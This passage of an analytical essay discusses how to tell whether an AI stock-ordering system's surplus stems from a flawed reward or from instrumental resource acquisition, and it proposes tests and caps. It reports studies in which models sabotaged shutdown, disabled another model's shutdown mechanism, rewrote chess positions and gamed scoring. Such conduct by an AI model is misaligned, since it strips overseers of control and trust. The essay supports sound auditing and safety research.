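pit: 0.95³ × (pit reward) − 0.29

| Pit reward | Value of the pit | Value of the goal | Runs ending in a pit | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
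| 5 | 4.0 | 6.38 | 10 of 10 | The agent explored too little |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | 10 of 10 | The reward favours the pit |

The pit is the better choice only when its reward exceeds 7.774. When the pit's reward is 5, the agent does badly under its own reward because it falls into the nearby pit before it can discover the goal. Raising the reward to 20 makes entering the pit the best policy, so the problem is then a badly written reward. Jueng reports initially mistaking the agent's behaviour with a reward of 5 for exploitation of a flawed reward.

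In warehouse terms, the reward of 20 produces a specification gap and the reward of 5 produces a residual. Restoring the original penalty should send the agent to the goal in either case, since agents trained with that penalty found it. An investigator who saw only that the behaviour improved would not know which problem they had fixed.

Jueng could calculate the best policy exactly because the grid is small. With lost sales and a long lead time, an auditor may have to use the best ordering rule they can find instead. Some of the residual will then be error in the auditor's estimate of C.

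### Why 207 unexplained units aren't evidence of acquisition

The residual includes the effect of any cause the auditor has left out, such as a miscount or a manager's manual purchase. Ordinary mistakes also explained much of the language models' residuals.

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that one ordering system in 20 has a fault that would leave 207 extra units, and one in 10,000 gathers resources for later aims and would leave the same number. A fault is 500 times as likely as acquisition before the stock count, and the ratio is the same afterward because both would leave the same surplus. A larger surplus wouldn't change this ratio unless faults rarely produced surpluses of that size.

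Ruling out known faults makes both acquisition and unknown faults more likely. A stronger case for acquisition needs behaviour that would be expected from acquisition but not from faults. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a way to look for such behaviour, which is to calculate the policies that make a suspected outcome most and least likely, then compare the agent's decisions with them. The agent's behaviour counts as evidence of intention only if the agent had a lot of influence over the outcome and its decisions were close to the best ones for bringing it about.

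An auditor would have to choose carefully which outcome to test. If the reward doesn't include storage costs, an agent that follows it faithfully will also appear to be trying to fill the building. The method is more informative for outcomes that the reward doesn't value at all.

### What each explanation predicts

The four changes below could distinguish between the explanations for the warehouse's 400 units. The figures apply if the system keeps forecasting average demand of 110.

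| Change | Wrong holding cost | Software fault or poor training | Instrumental acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the holding cost from 0.023 to 2.00 | Target falls from 193 to 135 | A fault keeps adding stock above the new target; retraining may cure poor training | Stock falls less than calculated |
| Announce that demand ends after this week and leftovers are worthless | Target falls to 102 | No consistent pattern | Stock stays high if it has some later use |
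| Offer spare cash, storage or supplier options that don't help the reward, at a small charge | System declines | No consistent pattern | System accepts repeatedly |
| Cap stock at 250 | No effect, because the target is already lower | Orders stop at the cap | System looks for a way around the cap |

Ending demand for a product works as a test because an error in the holding cost then hardly matters. The critical ratio is about 8/20 whether storage costs 0.023 or 2.00, as in a shop that throws away unsold stock. The test works only if the written reward treats leftover stock as worthless and the agent has a way to learn that demand is ending. An agent that sees only past sales can't know that a product is about to be discontinued.

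The offers are the most direct test of acquisition. Supplier options, which give the right to buy goods later at an agreed price, could be useful in a shortage, so they have to be for goods the company doesn't sell. The storage should be somewhere the company doesn't operate. The small charge gives a system that follows its reward a reason to decline. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting instructions and nudges can produce behaviour that looks like a motive. Describing cheap storage as a bargain in the prompt would be such a nudge.

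This test doesn't work on most trained ordering agents, because they can only choose an order quantity. They have few ways to benefit from extra stock, since they have no bank account and can't sign a lease, but that doesn't prove they have no further aims. A language model that runs a shop can do much more, so the test is more relevant to it.

The cap should be above C. A cap of 150 would reduce the reward of an agent with the capital-only charge by nearly 4 a week, giving it an ordinary reason to look for loopholes, such as ordering the same goods under another product code. A cap of 250 would not reduce its reward, so any effort to get around that cap would need another explanation.

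Comparing products also helps distinguish the two explanations. The capital-only charge adds far more surplus of the short-lived item, which loses its value within weeks, than of the durable one. A system gathering resources for later should stock more of the durable item, which it could still use or sell in a year.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently.

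### Why ordinary causes come first

Flawed objectives and systems that exploit them are common. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour from researchers who were mostly studying something else. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested models, mostly from 2025, in eight settings where an unintended action would score well (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026). In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. These results make a flawed objective a reasonable explanation to check first, though they don't show how often companies get holding costs wrong.

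Checking for ordinary causes is also quick. Reading the reward function and searching the ledger might take a few days, and the results are useful even if they don't settle the question of acquisition, because a company would want to find a duplicated order anyway.

The ordinary explanations also make numerical predictions that can turn out to be wrong, such as that the target will fall to 135. The claim that the system is gathering resources is compatible with almost any stock level until someone specifies what it would gather and how much.

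*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. Much of the rest looked like signing at random until a treat arrived.

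Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recommend control conditions, statistical tests and a clear statement of the more ordinary explanation that a study has to rule out. They also point out that a system shouldn't be compared with perfect behaviour, because random variation makes any system imperfect. An auditor should therefore compare a warehouse's stock with the range of levels that an ordinary, slightly flawed agent would hold. With a holding cost of 0.023 that range is very wide, so the auditor should correct the cost before reading much into any stock left unexplained.

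The closest precedent is Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 analysis of models that seemed to resist being shut down. In the original experiment, by Palisade Research, a model worked through a series of maths problems until a message warned that asking for the next one would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing the instructions and the timing, and counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately:

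| Version | Compliance over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

The researchers concluded that the model was trying to finish its task and couldn't determine which instruction took priority. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time once the priority was clear. The threat of replacement didn't lower compliance, as it should have if the models had a strong drive to survive. But Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so it may not have treated the threat as real.

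Unclear instructions don't explain every model's behaviour. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that wording greatly affected the results of Palisade's more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% after Palisade told it that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. Google DeepMind found Palisade's wording less effective than its own, but didn't test Grok 4.

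One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the kind of instrumental reasoning that worries safety researchers, and that an explicit instruction only overrides it. One of the researchers replied that a model protecting its current task is different from one that protects itself regardless of the task. The same distinction separates safety stock from instrumental acquisition. The commenter has a point, though, that a company can't write an explicit instruction against every resource a system might find useful.

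Testing ordinary explanations doesn't always clear the system. *Model Incrimination* describes investigations in which researchers looked for possible explanations in a model's written reasoning, then tested them by changing the environment. They concluded that the model Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it tended to prefer less effort, and that reward hacking by the most advanced models they studied was strategic.

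### Evidence of resource-seeking in current models

Most of the evidence for acquisition is indirect. Summerfield and colleagues note that experiments often measure power-seeking by whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one chess study they discuss, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. They accept that this is cheating, but object that the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, when these may just have been bad moves. Neither cheating at chess nor resisting shutdown involves gathering money, storage or supplies.

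The newer results on self-preservation are mixed. In an experiment described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), another Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal, and said that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models protected other models from shutdown even without such language. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with.

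Reinforcement learning may make models more likely to exploit flawed objectives. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The training raised the rate at which models exploited their instructions by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others. This is a further reason to check the objective first, but a model that has learned to do whatever scores well might also gather resources if that scored well.

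The experiments in which language models placed orders are more relevant to stock. They showed little sign of resource-seeking, but none of them let a model gather something its task didn't need.

### When the written reward makes acquisition worthwhile

A wrong reward can make acquisition worthwhile, so the two explanations, which the test has so far treated as rivals, can both be true. Suppose two shops each need 200 units, and a supplier with only 300 divides them in proportion to the orders. If both shops order 200, each gets 150. If one orders 400 and the other still orders 200, the first gets 200 and the second gets 100. An agent whose reward counts only its own shop's missed sales therefore gains by taking supply that the other shop needed.

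Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result. They define the power of a situation, s, as the reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible rewards:

power(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × average of (best total reward from s − reward in s)

g is the discount factor. Subtracting the reward in s leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as g approaches 1. If the reward in each situation is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a situation the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay or move to one other situation and remain there, the power is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

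The proof swaps rewards between situations. Suppose an agent can end up in one of two rooms or be permanently shut down. For every reward function that ranks shutdown first, swapping the values of shutdown and a room gives one that ranks that room first. Only two of the six possible rankings put shutdown first, so a patient agent avoids it under the other four. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it.

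They acknowledge that the theorem covers only optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of situations, and that trained agents are rarely optimal. They also note that designers try to write good rewards, so a real reward isn't a random draw. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many decision-makers that aren't optimal, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

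Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting rewards reveals much about behaviour. If the single shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep, the same counting argument would imply that most agents choose to go there and never leave. If that seems wrong because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states wasn't a good guide in the original case either. Thorstad also argues that an agent maximises its own reward, so facts about rearranged versions of that reward reveal little about what it will do.

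Thorstad mainly criticizes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. An agent could hoard stock without seeking nearly that much power, so the criticism doesn't rule out modest acquisition. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would acquire stock in particular. Cash can buy a short-lived item next week, but the item can't be sold for cash once it has lost its value, so an agent keeping its options open might prefer to hold cash instead of stock.

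A company can read the reward it wrote for its ordering system, so the auditor doesn't need to average over possible rewards. If that reward makes gathering stock worthwhile, the extra stock is part of C, and "wrong reward" and "acquisition" are both correct descriptions of it. Correcting the reward should remove the extra stock. In the two-shop example, charging the agent for missed sales at both shops would remove the gain from ordering 400.

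This limits what we can conclude from a small residual. The warehouse with 195 units has almost no unexplained stock, but its system could still be gathering something that nobody included in the calculation.

### Costs that could excuse any stockpile

An auditor who is free to choose the costs and the demand distribution can find an ordinary explanation even for the 400 units. If demand follows the power law with an exponent of 2 and a mean of 100, a penalty of only about 1.45 per missed sale justifies that quantity at the written holding cost.

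An auditor who writes down the costs before counting the stock has much less freedom to choose costs that justify it. The auditor can also check the assumed demand distribution against past sales. Under the power law, demand would exceed 300 units about once in 36 weeks, or roughly three times in two years. Under the normal distribution, this would almost never happen. If two years of records contain no such week, the power law is a weak explanation for the stock, although it would still produce a record like that about 5% of the time. For a new product with few records, the auditor may have to accept that several explanations fit.

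### Limiting the damage during the investigation

Goods spoil and money runs out during an audit, and if the system really is gathering resources, the delay could be harmful. In response to a similar objection, Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't accept weaker evidence of scheming, even if the possible harm is great. But a company can still consider that harm when deciding what to do while it waits for the evidence.

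The company can refuse any order that would take the short-lived item above 150 units. Once the existing surplus has sold, storage and missed sales will cost about 106 a week, compared with 84 at the best stock level and 600 at 400 units. The cap works whether the overstocking comes from a wrong cost figure, a repeated order or acquisition, so the company can apply it before finding the cause.

A cap needs more care when running out is dangerous. A hospital should set it well above the highest plausible value of A and let a pharmacist override it. If the system can also sign contracts or move money, those actions need limits too. The software should record every order it refuses, because otherwise the cap would hide how much the system tried to buy.
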